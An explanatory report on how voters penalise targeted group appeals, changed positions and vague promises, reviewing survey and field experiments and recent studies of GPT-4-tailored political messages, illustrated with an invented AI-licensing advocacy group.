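# Voter and Audience Penalties for Targeted Appeals and Perceived Inconsistency

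## What counts as a targeted appeal, a changed position or a vague promise

In political science, a voter penalty is the support a speaker loses because of what they said, whom it was meant for, or how it fits with their earlier statements. Voters may object that a candidate courts a group they do not belong to, has changed position, or will not say exactly what he or she wants. Researchers have run experiments on these reactions since at least the 1970s, mostly with fictional candidates and mostly in the United States. Groups that campaign for laws on artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar problem because they ask people with little in common to back the same rules.

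### One law, four reasons

Suppose an advocacy group wants one law, which would require companies to get a licence from a national regulator before training an advanced AI system. The group tells parents that the law would keep untested chatbots away from children. It tells workers that employers could no longer replace them with software nobody has checked. It tells nationalists that their country, rather than a few foreign companies, would decide which systems operate there. It tells scientists that the regulator could stop a system that humans might lose control of, which in the worst case could cause human extinction.

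The law is the group's policy request, and the reason or harm that a message puts first is its frame, so the group has one request and four frames. These frames don't contradict one another, because a law can protect children and also lower the risk of extinction. Other reasons for the same law could conflict. If the group promised workers that licences would slow automation, and promised investors that licences would speed it up by building trust, at least one promise would be false. People may also object to the group's motive even when its leaflets are consistent. For example, if the staff care mostly about extinction and talk about children because that message polls well, a parent who finds out may mind.

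Suppose the group varies the request itself, telling parents that it wants a ban on advanced AI, scientists that it wants licences, and nationalists that domestic firms would be exempt. The group is contradicting itself, because no single law does all of this. But different requests can be compatible. If the group asks for age limits when it addresses parents and retraining money when it addresses workers, it is consistent, because one programme can include both.

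A request can also change over time. For example, the group might have asked for voluntary safety tests two years ago and ask for licences today. This is repositioning, which critics call "flip-flopping". The two positions conflict, but if the group has openly dropped the old one, its current request doesn't contradict anything else it now wants. Robison (2016), in *The Role of Elite Accounts in Mitigating the Negative Effects of Repositioning*, points out that people often use "flip-flop" for a politician who switches back and forth several times, whereas the experiments mostly study a single switch.

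Finally, the group could tell everyone that it wants "strong rules for advanced AI", which could mean a ban, a licence or only a duty to report. A statement is ambiguous if it leaves open which of several policies the speaker favours. The group's statement doesn't contradict anything because it commits the group to so little.

Researchers do not always keep these cases apart. In *Varieties of Ambiguity*, Nasr tested four kinds of ambiguous rhetoric (vagueness, ambivalence, negative messaging and flip-flopping) on around 22,000 people in 14 European countries. Koedam (2021), in *Avoidance, ambiguity, alternation*, groups three tactics as "position blurring". A formal model in *Strategic ambiguity of party positions in multi-party competition* (2018) links blurred messages toward different audiences with an ambiguous position overall. Grouping the cases makes some sense, because a journalist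 who hears "ban", "licence" and "exemption" from the same group in one week knows about as little of what it would settle for as one who hears only "strong rules". But the first journalist has also caught the group saying incompatible things, so evidence that voters tolerate vagueness is not yet evidence that they would tolerate incompatible statements.

### Who gets the message, and what is in it

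Targeting means choosing which audience receives a message, and tailoring means changing the content to suit the audience. A campaign can do either alone. If the licensing group mails one general leaflet to parents only, it targets without tailoring. If it writes four leaflets for four different audiences and puts them all on its public website, where anyone can compare them, it tailors without targeting.

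In *Targeting and/or tailoring*, Gahn and Kruschinski (2026) examined all 4,760 advertisements that six German parties and their leading candidates bought on Facebook and Instagram in the last four weeks of the 2021 election. The parties rarely combined targeting with tailoring. Targeting was associated with a difference in how often an advertisement appeared on people's screens, but tailoring was not. This result does not show whether either technique changed anyone's mind.

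The vocabulary is not settled. In *Persuasive Political Targeting*, Druckman (2023) uses "targeting" to mean deliberately matching a message, its source or its setting to the receiver. He excludes cases where a campaign picks an audience but sends it a general message, such as a plain reminder to vote. Much of the "targeting" in his review is therefore what this report calls tailoring, and a reader who misses this could think the choice of audience caused an effect that came from the wording.

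A group appeal, which is narrower than either, is a statement that promises to serve, or sides with, a named group. In *When Pandering is Not Persuasive*, Hersh and Schaffner (2011) gave survey respondents a typical example, in which a fictional candidate for Congress vows to "work hard on behalf of" unions, Latinos, religious conservatives or the middle class. A frame need not name a beneficiary. Druckman describes a study by Luttig and Lavine that presented a tax cut for businesses as a way either to avoid losing workers or to gain more of them. The licensing group could likewise argue in its leaflet for workers that unchecked software makes dangerous mistakes, which is only a frame. If it adds "we stand with working people", the leaflet also contains a group appeal.

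A mistargeted voter is someone who receives a targeted appeal but doesn't belong to the group it names. The term comes from *Targeted Campaign Appeals and the Value of Ambiguity* (Hersh and Schaffner, 2013), which found that these voters penalised the candidate enough to cancel out the appeal's gains. An outsider might react badly even if the candidate has said nothing inconsistent. Hersh and Schaffner's earlier paper suggests two possible reasons: the appeal may hint at policies the outsider dislikes, or it may suggest that the candidate would put the named group's concerns ahead of everyone else's.

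### Distance from the voter, and doubts about the speaker

Researchers usually place positions on a scale to separate dislike of a policy from dislike of the person proposing it. *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity* (Tomz and Van Houweling, 2009) used a seven-point scale from a large increase in government services to a large decrease. A voter's ideal point, *v*, is the point the voter likes best. If the speaker's position is *p*, the distance between them is |*v* − *p*|, and on the simplest theory the voter prefers whoever is closer.

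A scale of positions on AI regulation might run from 1 (no new rules) to 7 (a complete ban), with mandatory testing at 4 and licensing at 5. A parent whose ideal point is 4 is one step from a group that supports licensing. If the group switches to supporting a ban, the distance grows to three steps, and any support it loses because of the added distance is a proximity cost. For a scientist who wanted a ban all along, the same move shrinks the distance from two steps to zero. If the scientist still thinks less of the group afterward, distance cannot be the reason. Any support the group loses because the change itself makes it look dishonest, weak or unreliable, whatever its new position, is a character cost.

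Both penalties seem to be real. Robison, summarizing earlier experiments, writes that changing position tended to hurt politicians even among voters whose views they moved toward, though it hurt them more among voters whose views they moved away from. The usual explanation is that people use consistency as an easy way to judge whether they can trust a politician later.

For the parent, the two penalties are mixed together, but researchers can separate them in several ways. They can ask about character directly, as in *When is Changing Policy Positions Costly for Politicians*, which reports ratings of a candidate's character alongside overall evaluations. They can also hide the position, as in the second of Robison's two experiments, which told respondents whether a member of Congress had switched on a patent bill but not which side the member was on. To study vague statements, Tomz and Van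 Houweling compared a precise candidate with a vague one whose range of possible positions was centered at the same distance from the voter. This holds distance fixed only if voters place a vague candidate near the midpoint, and they may instead assume that the candidate agrees with them.

Vagueness may lead voters to judge a candidate's character favourably or unfavourably. Tomz and Van Houweling mention an older conjecture that it makes a candidate look "evasive or spineless", but they also allow that some voters may see a broad position as a sign of flexibility.

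The idea of a proximity cost assumes that voters want the candidate closest to them. *Candidate Positioning and Voter Choice* (Tomz and Van Houweling, 2008) compares this assumption with two alternatives. Under "direction", voters like a candidate who pushes hard on their side of an issue. Under "discounting", they expect politicians to deliver only part of what they promise. More than 50 peer-reviewed articles, with data from over 20 countries, had tried to decide among the three, but the paper argues that the existing data and methods could not do so. The difference could matter a lot to an advocacy group, because a parent at 4 who expects the legislature to halve every demand might be quite happy for the group to ask for a ban.

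### From a lost vote to a measured penalty

The results of real campaigns don't reliably show whether a message loses support, because campaigns choose who sees it. Imagine that the licensing group mails its leaflet about chatbots to parents who have already signed a petition on online safety. Afterwards, 70% of them support the law, compared with 50% of other parents. Most of that gap may have existed before the leaflet was printed. Hersh and Schaffner quote a campaign manual that recommends deciding which audience is most receptive to a message and then sending it there. Penalties are even harder to see than gains, since a competent campaign keeps the leaflet away from people who would resent it. Researchers also can't rely on asking voters what they received, because people remember such contacts poorly.

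Vagueness poses a further difficulty because ambiguity in a statement is different from uncertainty in a voter, who does not know where the speaker stands. If the licensing group publishes a precise forty-page bill, a parent who never reads it is uncertain, although nothing in the bill is ambiguous. And a voter who hears "strong rules" may feel sure that it means the rules he or she already favours. Tomz and Van Houweling explain that most older studies measured uncertainty from every source at once. Some used the spread of voters' answers about where a candidate stood, but if all voters happened to make the same guess, the spread would be zero and they would look perfectly certain.

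Even with a perfect measure of vagueness, it would be hard to establish how vagueness affects voters' support. Candidates tend to be vague in front of audiences that will not punish them for it, which makes the penalty look smaller than it is. Voters also learn more about candidates they already like, so disliked candidates seem vaguer and the penalty looks too large. Voters may also believe that a favourite was more precise than he or she really was, which hides some of the benefit of vagueness. Nobody can say in advance whether these errors together will overstate or understate the penalty.

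A survey experiment gets around this by taking the choice of audience away from the campaign. Researchers write two versions of a text that differ in one respect and let chance decide which respondent reads which. With enough respondents, the two sets of people should be much alike in age, party, temper and everything else, so a difference in their average answers can be traced to the text. If parents who read the general leaflet rate the licensing group at 52 out of 100, and parents who read the workers' leaflet rate it at 45, the estimated penalty for mistargeting is seven points, give or take sampling error. (These numbers are also invented.)

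A limitation of the method is that everyone in the experiment reads the text, whereas most parents would never come across a leaflet meant for workers. The seven points describe the effect on parents who have seen the leaflet but don't measure how many will see it, which is important for a group that puts all its leaflets online.

The measured penalty also depends a good deal on the comparison text. Hersh and Schaffner compared appeals to narrow groups with an appeal to the middle class, which they chose because nearly everyone feels included. In a poll they cite, 86% of Americans placed themselves somewhere between lower-middle and upper-middle class. Their penalty therefore measures how much worse narrow appeals did than a popular, inclusive promise. The experiment had no candidate who promised nothing to anyone, and such a candidate might have done no better than the one who courted unions.

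The same problem affects studies of changed positions, as Robison's second experiment shows. Some respondents read nothing about the politician's record on the patent bill. Compared with that baseline, a politician who had switched without explanation scored 0.40 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings vary from person to person) lower, and one whom fact-checkers had cleared of the same charge scored 0.28 lower. The penalty for switching is therefore about 0.12 when measured against the politician who was accused and cleared, and most of the damage seems to come from the accusation.

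The choice of comparison can also inflate the measured penalty. In a survey experiment with 2,694 respondents, *Candidate Repositioning, Valence, and a Backfire Effect from Criticism* (Gooch 2022) found that holding a steady position on asylum seekers raised a candidate's ratings and that switching lowered them. A study that compares a switcher only with a steady candidate counts the lost reward for steadiness as part of the penalty for switching.

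The right comparison for the licensing group depends on what it would do instead of sending the workers' leaflet. If it would send nothing, it needs to know how parents who saw that leaflet differ from parents who saw none. If it would send one general leaflet about public safety, it needs to know how parents who saw the workers' leaflet differ from parents who saw the general one. The effect could easily be positive in one comparison and negative in the other.

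## How voters react to appeals aimed at groups they do not belong to

Much of what political scientists know about mistargeted voters starts with an experiment that Hersh and Schaffner ran with 2,500 Americans in a national survey in October 2010, just before the congressional elections. Each respondent read a short description of a fictional candidate named Williams, who was either a Democrat or a Republican and had vowed to work hard for one of four groups: the middle class, Latinos, unions or religious conservatives. Hersh and Schaffner assigned the party and the group at random, which made eight versions. Respondents then rated how likely they would be to vote for Williams if they lived in his district, from 0 ("very unlikely") to 100 ("very likely").

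When Williams promised to work for the middle class, his average rating was near the middle of the scale whichever party he belonged to. When he named a narrower group, it usually fell to around 30. With a promise to religious conservatives, the Republican Williams averaged 40.5 and the Democratic Williams 23.4, about half the Democrat's rating with the middle-class promise. The typical drop was large, nearly half the 43-point gap between the average ratings that strong Democrats (56) and strong Republicans (13) gave the Democratic Williams.

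### Members and outsiders

These averages mix the people Williams was courting with everyone else. To separate them, Hersh and Schaffner fitted a regression that controls for party loyalty and compares each narrow promise with the middle-class one. Adding up its coefficients gives the following changes in his rating, in points out of 100. (For religious conservatives, "members" means born-again Christians.)

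| Williams's party | Group he promised to work for | Change among members | Change among everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | Religious conservatives | +22.6 | −29.8 |
| Republican | Latinos | +17.5 | −22.2 |
| Republican | Unions | −13.4 | −21.6 |
| Democrat | Religious conservatives | −9.7 | −35.9 |
| Democrat | Latinos | 0.0 | −19.1 |
| Democrat | Unions | +6.4 | −18.3 |

Voters outside the targeted group penalized Williams in every row. Among members, the only change that Hersh and Schaffner could confidently distinguish from chance was the rise among born-again Christians when a Republican courted religious conservatives. The rise was about 40 points among politically active born-again Christians, meaning those who had gone to meetings, put up signs, campaigned or donated that year.

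Hersh and Schaffner suggest that born-again Christians regard only some Republicans as allies, so they can learn from the promise whether Williams is one. Union members may already assume that a Democrat will work for them, in which case they learn nothing new from the promise. The experiment didn't test either idea. The 17-point gap between the two candidates who courted religious conservatives comes mostly from born-again Christians, who reacted positively to the Republican's promise and, if anything, negatively to the Democrat's. Everyone else disliked the promise from both candidates.

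The evidence that Latinos and union members gave Williams no extra support is much weaker than the evidence that outsiders punished him. About 7% of the sample was Hispanic, and 1,791 people gave usable ratings, which leaves roughly 16 Hispanic respondents for each version of Williams, too few for precise estimates. In the full sample, Hispanics rated the Republican about 17 points higher when he courted Latinos. Among only independents and people who lean toward a party, Hispanics rated him about 47 points lower for the same promise. Hersh and Schaffner report this second result as statistically reliable, but it probably rests on about six people per version, and I'd be surprised if a larger sample reproduced it.

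The 2011 paper, which Hersh and Schaffner wrote for a political science conference, contains only this experiment, while their 2013 journal article draws on several. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Barack and Mitt, take note*, which described the article before it came out, reports that the later tests covered people in union households, gun owners, born-again Christians and Latinos. In the new wording, Williams pledged to "represent the interests of Latinos in Congress". Latinos rated him about the same whether they read this or a pledge to the middle class, but non-Latinos rated him about 25 points lower when they read the Latino pledge. That drop is close to the 19 and 22 points in the first experiment, so the penalty from people outside the group does not seem to depend on the exact wording.

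The two versions differ in emphasis. The 2011 paper presents religious conservatives as an exception, a group that a Republican can benefit from courting. In the 2013 article, Hersh and Schaffner conclude more broadly that voters rarely prefer a targeted promise to a general one and seem to like appeals to broad principles and shared benefits.

### What else could lower the rating

Robison, Stubager and colleagues, in *Does Class-Based Campaigning Work?*, object that the experiment cannot show whether the middle-class promise itself raised Williams's rating, because it lacks a more generic candidate for comparison. If the promise did raise it, part of the measured penalty among outsiders is the loss of that increase.

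The experiment also cannot separate a proximity cost from the other reason outsiders might have for objecting, because respondents were asked only about voting for Williams. A proximity cost arises when someone rates him lower because they expect him to make strikes easier and dislike the idea. Someone with no view on strikes might also rate him lower, for fear that he will neglect everybody outside the unions.

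How respondents learned of the promise also matters. They read a third-person account of a vow Williams had made during the campaign, as they might in a newspaper, rather than a leaflet addressed to somebody else. The penalty therefore fits a promise that is leaked or reported better than one delivered to the wrong voter. Respondents also weren't told that Williams had said something different to another audience, so the penalty is not evidence of how voters react when they catch a candidate contradicting himself.

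About a third of the respondents chose "not sure" instead of giving a rating, and Hersh and Schaffner excluded them. The share was similar in all eight versions, so this probably didn't distort the comparison between promises. But people who have no opinion of a stranger after two sentences may also not be upset by a narrow promise, so the average penalty in a whole electorate could be smaller than the table suggests. It could also be smaller because real voters usually know more about a candidate than a party and a promise, and Hersh and Schaffner note that people react strongly to new information when they have little else to go on.

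### How much can leak before the promise stops paying

Campaigns act as though voters outside a targeted group dislike appeals to it. Hersh and Schaffner describe a study by Hillygus and Shields, which found that candidates raised divisive social issues more often in political mail logged by a random sample of Americans than in their television advertisements. But mailing lists are imperfect and journalists read leaflets too, so a campaign needs to know how many outsiders can see a narrow promise before the promise does more harm than good.

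Suppose that a share *m* of voters belongs to the group and that each member's rating rises by *g* points. The remaining share, 1 − *m*, are outsiders, and each outsider who sees the promise lowers his or her rating by *l* points. If all the members see it and a fraction *r* of the outsiders do, the average change across all voters is

*m* × *g* − *r* × (1 − *m*) × *l*.

This is zero when

*r* = (*m* × *g*) / ((1 − *m*) × *l*),

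which is the break-even leak rate. Below it the promise gains support overall, and above it the promise loses support. Because the gains and losses come from Hersh and Schaffner's comparison, the formula assumes that everyone who doesn't see the narrow promise hears the middle-class one instead.

Born-again Christians made up 32% of the sample. For a Republican who courts religious conservatives, the members' side is 0.32 × 22.6, or about 7.2 points, and the outsiders' side is 0.68 × 29.8, or about 20.3 points. The break-even leak rate is therefore about 36%, which means that the promise pays as long as fewer than roughly one outsider in three sees it. (This is arithmetic on the paper's figures and not a result that Hersh and Schaffner report.)

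When the targeted group is small, far fewer outsiders can hear the promise before it loses the candidate more support than it gains. Union members were about 7% of the sample, so outsiders outnumbered them thirteen to one. For a Democrat who courts unions, the break-even rate is about 2.6%, and even that depends on a 6.4-point gain among members that could easily be due to chance. A Republican who courts unions would lose support even if no outsider heard the promise, because union members themselves rated him lower for it. A Republican who courts Latinos breaks even at about 6%, but the gain behind that figure may also be due to chance.

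For a campaign that buys a mailing list, the calculation depends instead on the share of recipients who don't belong to the targeted group. The mailing breaks even when that share is *g* / (*g* + *l*). For the Republican's appeal to religious conservatives, the break-even share is about 43%, and a competent campaign should be able to stay below it. Latinos are harder to target accurately. Hersh told Yale Alumni Magazine that about 25% of the people whom campaigns target as Latino don't identify that way. If Latinos are indifferent to the promise and outsiders rate the candidate 25 points lower, a mailing with that error rate lowers the candidate's average rating among recipients by about six points.

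These sums wrongly treat every rating point as equally valuable. A strong Democrat who lowers a Republican's rating from 25 to 5 was never going to vote for him, so he loses no vote, whereas a smaller drop in an undecided voter's rating might lose him one. The sums also leave out turnout. Hersh and Schaffner point out that a narrow promise may bring a group's members to the polls without changing whom they prefer, which their experiment could not measure. Senders also have only partial control over the leak rate, and an advocacy group that publishes everything it writes has the least.

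### When newspapers carry the speech

During the 2012 presidential campaign, the Republican candidate Mitt Romney talked to donors at a private event about "the other 47%" of voters. Someone secretly recorded him, the recording reached the press, and the backlash was severe. García-Jimeno and Yildirim (2024), in *Persuasion and Dissuasion in Political Campaigns*, use this episode to introduce their study of how often such episodes happen and how much they hurt candidates. They examined 415 US Senate races between 1980 and 2012, using 4,076 polls and 210,848 newspaper articles.

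Their model has a break-even leak rate of its own. A candidate chooses each day between a speech for loyal supporters and a speech for undecided voters. The loyal supporters will never switch parties, but a speech aimed at them raises their turnout and gains the candidate *T* points in the polls. If newspapers report the speech, it also drives away undecided voters and costs *S* points. A centrist speech gains *C* points if newspapers report it, and nothing otherwise. With *p* as the chance of being reported, the partisan speech is worth *T* − *pS* and the centrist one is worth *pC*. The two are equal when

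*p* = *T* / (*S* + *C*).

The candidate should talk to loyal supporters if coverage is less likely than this, and to the centre if it is more likely. The formula resembles the one for Williams, but it also counts the gain among centrists that the candidate passes up.

Newspapers must also choose whether to follow a candidate, because coverage is expensive and readers care more about partisan speeches than cautious ones. If candidates only made cautious speeches, editors would stop sending reporters, and candidates could then safely return to partisan ones. Neither side can settle on one choice, so in the model both vary their choices unpredictably. Yildirim told Knowledge at Wharton, her university's magazine, that politicians make partisan statements "knowing those messages may also reach voters they were not meant for."

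To identify articles that reported partisan speeches, the researchers took the thousand most common two- and three-word phrases in the coverage of each race and scored each phrase by whether it appeared mainly in articles about the Democrat or the Republican. They counted an article about the Democrat as a report of a speech for loyal supporters if it was full of distinctively Democratic phrases, and as a report of centrist speech otherwise. They then compared the mix of articles between one poll and the next with the change in each candidate's support. Whatever one candidate gains from undecided voters, the other loses, so adding the two candidates' changes together cancels out those voters and leaves the effect on turnout.

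Coverage and polls could still move together for some third reason, such as a scandal. García-Jimeno and Yildirim therefore used sports games as a source of variation in coverage that was unrelated to the campaign. Newspapers have less room for politics on days with important games, and the schedule doesn't depend on what a Senate candidate said that week. They collected more than 600,000 daily records from football, baseball, basketball and college leagues and matched them to the states where the teams had supporters.

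They estimate that Democrats aimed their speech at loyal supporters 56% of the time and Republicans 45% of the time. A 10% increase in such speech gained a Democrat 3.3 percentage points of the vote but a Republican only 0.8. Candidates typically win these races by about five points. Democrats probably gained more because their supporters vote less regularly, so more of them could still be persuaded to turn out. Undecided voters also punished Democrats more harshly for partisan speeches that the press reported widely. Democrats' larger gains and larger penalties roughly offset each other, and newspapers covered both parties at similar rates.

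This is useful support for Hersh and Schaffner because it comes from real elections and includes the gain in turnout that their experiment left out, but it is much less direct than their experiment. The researchers never observed who was in the room, and an article can contain many phrases peculiar to one candidate because it describes his home town or his divorce. The split between turnout and switching depends on assuming that, whatever the candidates say, loyal supporters never change sides and undecided voters turn out at a constant rate. The sports data help only if games affect the polls through coverage alone. That is doubtful close to an election, but the results held when the researchers left those games out. All the articles are from newspapers, and most predate the use of social media for political news, where a partisan clip may leak faster and reach different people.

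### Outsiders who don't mind

Robison and colleagues ran the comparison missing from the Williams experiments, using a fictional candidate in surveys in the United States and Denmark. Some respondents learned only the candidate's party and the office he was seeking. Others also read a statement in which he complained that politicians had paid too much attention to the upper middle class and said it was time to prioritise working-class people "like construction workers and cleaners". The Danish survey had 2,025 respondents, and the American one had 1,884, recruited through an online marketplace for small jobs.

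People who called themselves working class rated the candidate 20 to 30 points higher on a 100-point scale (converted from the original 0 to 1) when he made the appeal. Upper-middle-class respondents barely reacted, although the statement named them as the people who had been getting too much. The one exception was an American Republican, whom they rated higher for making the appeal, though they were not reliably more willing to vote for him. In a second Danish survey, 1,506 people answered a question about voting instead of general opinion. Support again rose by about 20 points among the working class and barely changed among the upper middle class.

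This is evidence against the idea that people resent any appeal that leaves them out. When an appeal loses no support among outsiders, the formula sets no upper limit on the leak rate, so a candidate like this could air the appeal on television.

The missing control group probably explains some of the difference from Hersh and Schaffner, but I doubt it explains all of it, because the name of the group seems to matter a great deal. Republican Williams lost ground even with union members when he promised to work for unions, while a Republican who sided with the working class gained from working-class voters. When that same candidate appealed to the upper middle class instead, working-class respondents turned against him. Unions are organisations with leaders, demands and a long alliance with one party, whereas "the working class" is a description that most people feel warmly about. Robison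 and colleagues cite a 2012 American survey in which respondents rated their feelings toward the working class at 82 out of 100 on average, compared with 76 for the middle class and 50 for the rich.

Their data also offer evidence on whether outsiders are really reacting to policy. In most of the comparisons, upper-middle-class respondents placed the candidate further to the left after the working-class appeal. So they did read a policy into the group's name, as Hersh and Schaffner thought outsiders might, but they didn't like him any less. Working-class respondents mostly didn't change where they placed him, but they became more likely to say that he cared about people like them, listened to them and respected them.

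Research on advertisements aimed at women seems consistent with these results. According to an LSE (2015) summary of one study, such advertisements won support for a candidate whether or not the candidate was a woman. Robison and colleagues cite the same study as evidence against a general backlash from voters outside the targeted group.

*Policies, But for Whom?*, a more recent British experiment, finds a backlash among people who thought the targeted group unimportant, rather than among non-members in general. In August 2024, a nationally representative sample of adults judged parties' promises to various social groups on health, housing, the environment and the economy. Naming a group gained the parties nothing on any of the four issues. Voters tended to punish appeals to women, while appeals to workers made little difference.

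If that is right, "mistargeted" is slightly misleading, because a man who thinks women's concerns matter is an outsider who won't object. For a group that nearly everyone values, *m* in the formula should count everyone who values it, not only its members, and the break-even leak rate would be far higher than the membership figures imply. For a group that few people value, the rate could be lower, since some of its own members may object. This could explain why the British result differs from the American ones, since Robison and colleagues chose a popular group and Hersh and Schaffner chose three that divide Americans. But the British result comes from one experiment, and it tested parties, which voters already have firm opinions about, whereas nobody had heard of Williams.

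### Members who object to their own appeal

In *When Group Appeals Backfire*, Haffert, Palmtag and Schraff (2024) found a penalty even though people in the countryside saw only rural appeals and people in towns saw only urban ones. In September 2021, they surveyed about 2,500 people in Germany and England and showed them a parliamentary candidate with an ordinary life story. In the control version, he wanted to be "a voice for everyone in our country". In the rural versions, he said that politicians had paid too much attention to big cities, and he sided with rural areas. The urban versions reversed this. He expressed his support either in general terms or by promising investment or support for the area's way of life.

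Rural Germans rated the candidate between 0.3 and 0.6 points higher on a ten-point scale for siding with them, although the smallest of these gains, for investment, may be due to chance. In England, only the promise to defend the rural way of life helped, by 0.5 points. These rural voters still preferred a narrow appeal to one that included everybody, a preference Hersh and Schaffner thought was rare. By contrast, city dwellers in both countries rated the candidate about 0.7 points lower when he promised cities investment or cultural support, and about 1.1 points lower when he simply took their side. Haffert and colleagues had expected urban appeals to work less well than rural ones, but still to produce a small gain.

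Part of the reason is that city dwellers identify less strongly with where they live. But even those with a strong urban identity were neutral toward the appeal in England and disliked it in Germany. Haffert and colleagues argue that people on the winning side of a social divide don't want politicians to remind them of it. They also point out that most earlier experiments tested appeals to disadvantaged groups, such as workers and rural people, and that members of these groups respond well while outsiders often don't react. If so, those experiments make group appeals look safer than they are. Status can't be the whole explanation, though, because non-Latinos marked Williams down by about 20 points even though Latinos are not the dominant group in the United States.

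Every urban appeal also began by complaining about the countryside, which could have caused the trouble. To test this, the researchers surveyed 2,850 residents of Germany's largest cities in the summer of 2022. They varied the policy (housing, innovation or the economy in general) and whether the candidate set city against country or said the policy would benefit both. Whatever the policy, city dwellers rejected it when the candidate presented it as a fight with the countryside, and responded well when she said everyone would gain. This survey included only city dwellers, so it remains unclear whether rural readers would have believed the friendlier version.

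## What tailored messages gain, and how recipients react when they notice the tailoring

A candidate who promises to work for unions tells every reader whom the promise is for. Campaigns can also tailor a message without naming a group, such as by showing pensioners one argument for a tax and students another. This should annoy fewer people outside the target group, but it is only worth doing if it wins more support than sending everyone the same good message. The intended readers may also notice the tailoring and resent it.

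### What a message can match

Druckman classifies tailoring by whether the campaign fits the message, its source or the setting to the receiver. President Truman tailored the setting in 1948 by sending observers ahead to each stop on his cross-country train tour to find out what worried people there. Andrew Jackson's campaign tailored the source in 1828 by sending party workers to find fellow partisans in Ohio. Most research concerns the message, which can match a receiver's identity, values, views on issues, motives or personality.

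Campaigns can tailor an appeal to a voter's identity through the language they use. In a study by Flores and Coppock that Druckman describes, people saw the same candidate's advertisement in Spanish or in English. The Spanish version raised support among bilingual viewers and lowered it among those who spoke only English.

Matching messages to an audience's values has had mixed results. Feinberg and Willer found that conservatives became more supportive of environmental laws when the message emphasized purity and sanctity, but Severson and Coleman found that religious and economic arguments for climate policies did not increase conservatives' support. Peterson and Simonovits tested a candidate who defended his tax policy by appealing to fairness. He gained little among people who already agreed with the policy and lost support among those who didn't, so an appeal to values can reduce support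 even if it names no group.

A campaign matches issues when it tells voters about a position they share with the candidate. Endres studied voters who received these messages about Mitt Romney in 2012, on subjects such as energy and gun rights. Democrats and independents became more likely to support Romney or to not vote.

### The gain over the best single message

Studies disagree about whether tailoring works partly because they compare it with different things. Suppose the licensing group has two advertisements and two audiences of equal size, and each advertisement raises support for the law by the following number of points. (The numbers are invented.)

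| Advertisement | Parents | Workers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| About children | +5 | +3 | +4 |
| About jobs | +1 | +4 | +2.5 |

If the group can run only one advertisement, it should choose the one about children, which gains 4 points on average. Showing each audience the advertisement that works best there gains 4.5 points, so tailoring adds half a point. A researcher would report a benefit of 1.25 points after comparing the tailored advertisements with one picked at random, and 2.5 points after comparing them with advertisements sent to the wrong audience. If the advertisement about children had worked best on workers too, tailoring would have gained nothing over the best single message.

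Ben Tappin and colleagues made this more demanding comparison in 2022, in survey experiments on an American immigration bill and on universal basic income. According to MIT News' *Study*, over 23,000 people took part in the first phase. Each watched one video advertisement or, in the control group, received only basic information about the policy. The researchers used the results to train a statistical model to predict which video would work best on each kind of person. In the second phase, over 5,000 people each saw the best video overall, a randomly chosen video, a video the model had picked for them, or only the basic information.

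The videos picked by the model were about 70% more persuasive than the best single video. According to Druckman's description of the study, they were 200% more persuasive than an arbitrary video. These percentages are relative to effects that may be small. For example, if the best single video raised support by three points, the matched videos would raise it by about five. The benefit also differed a lot between the two policies. In another test by Tappin and colleagues, with advertisements covering several issues, the matched advertisements did no better than the best single one.

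The model used between one and four characteristics of each viewer, such as party, age or moral values, and using one worked as well as using several. Perhaps finer divisions of the audience don't matter much, or perhaps the researchers had too little data to find the ones that do. Druckman says the model chose among 26 messages. If 23,000 people were divided evenly among them, each message would have fewer than 900, and four yes-or-no characteristics would split those into sixteen groups of about 55. Few campaigns could collect even that much data. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that an online seller learns whether people bought its goods, whereas a political campaign rarely gets such clear feedback.

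The gain may also shrink outside a survey. *The effectiveness of tailored online campaigning* reports a field experiment with the German Green Party before the 2024 European Parliament election. In randomly chosen postcode areas, middle-aged women saw social media advertisements written for them, while users elsewhere saw the party's generic ones. The campaign reached 686,000 women but changed neither turnout nor the Greens' share of the vote. Both measures cover everyone who could vote in an area, including people who never saw an advertisement, so they could easily miss a small effect on the women who did.

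### Messages written by language models

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can write a new message for each reader instead of choosing from existing ones. Two early papers seemed to disagree about whether this helps. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 political and demographic details about its readers and found its tailored messages no more persuasive than its best untailored one. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, found small gains from matching an advertisement to a reader's personality, but they compared good matches with poor ones, which makes a gain easier to find. In a simulation based on their results, replacing a typical mismatch with a full match moved about 2,500 of every 100,000 readers past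 the midpoint of a self-reported persuasion scale.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, compared generic and tailored messages from the same model. In May 2024, GPT-4 tried to change the opinions of 1,862 Americans on immigration and 1,819 on whether teachers should bring their political views into the classroom. Some people read a generic message, and others read one that GPT-4 had written using their age, religion, occupation, party and other details, under instructions not to mention them. Both kinds of message moved attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and the tailored ones did not do clearly better. The experiment could reliably detect differences larger than about 1.5 points, so it would probably have detected a 70% gain like the one in Tappin's study, which would have added roughly 2 to 3 points.

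The results may differ partly because GPT-4 mostly tailored how the arguments were presented. When Argyle and colleagues had a model condense each text to one sentence, the core arguments were much the same in the generic and tailored versions. Tappin's model could select from videos that made different kinds of appeal, including moral values and expert opinion. A campaign that gives parents one reason and workers another is closer to what Tappin tested.

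Later work hasn't settled the matter. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found that personalised donation appeals raised more than generic ones in its second study but not in its first. The paper's suggested explanation is that the second study's messages came from people more like the recipients. In both studies, messages personalised for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones, so an inaccurate mailing list could wipe out a small gain even if nobody minded being targeted. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reviews earlier research in which GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it knew its opponents' demographic details, but also cites other large studies in which tailoring added little to a strong generic prompt.

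### When the fit becomes too close

In most of these experiments, readers had no obvious sign that anyone had chosen or written the message for them. *How Much Tailoring Is too Much?* (Gahn, 2024) examines what happens as the tailoring becomes more noticeable. In summer 2021, a few months before Germany's federal election, 3,217 people representative of the voting population rated campaign messages in a factorial survey experiment. In this design, researchers vary several features of a text independently and at random, so they can estimate how much each feature or combination changes the rating.

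Gahn treated a message as more tailored the more of the reader's characteristics it fitted. To take an invented example, a party writing to a retired woman in a village might promise better healthcare for everyone, for women, for older women, or for older women in the countryside. Some tailored messages acknowledged that the party had used personal data, while others did not mention it.

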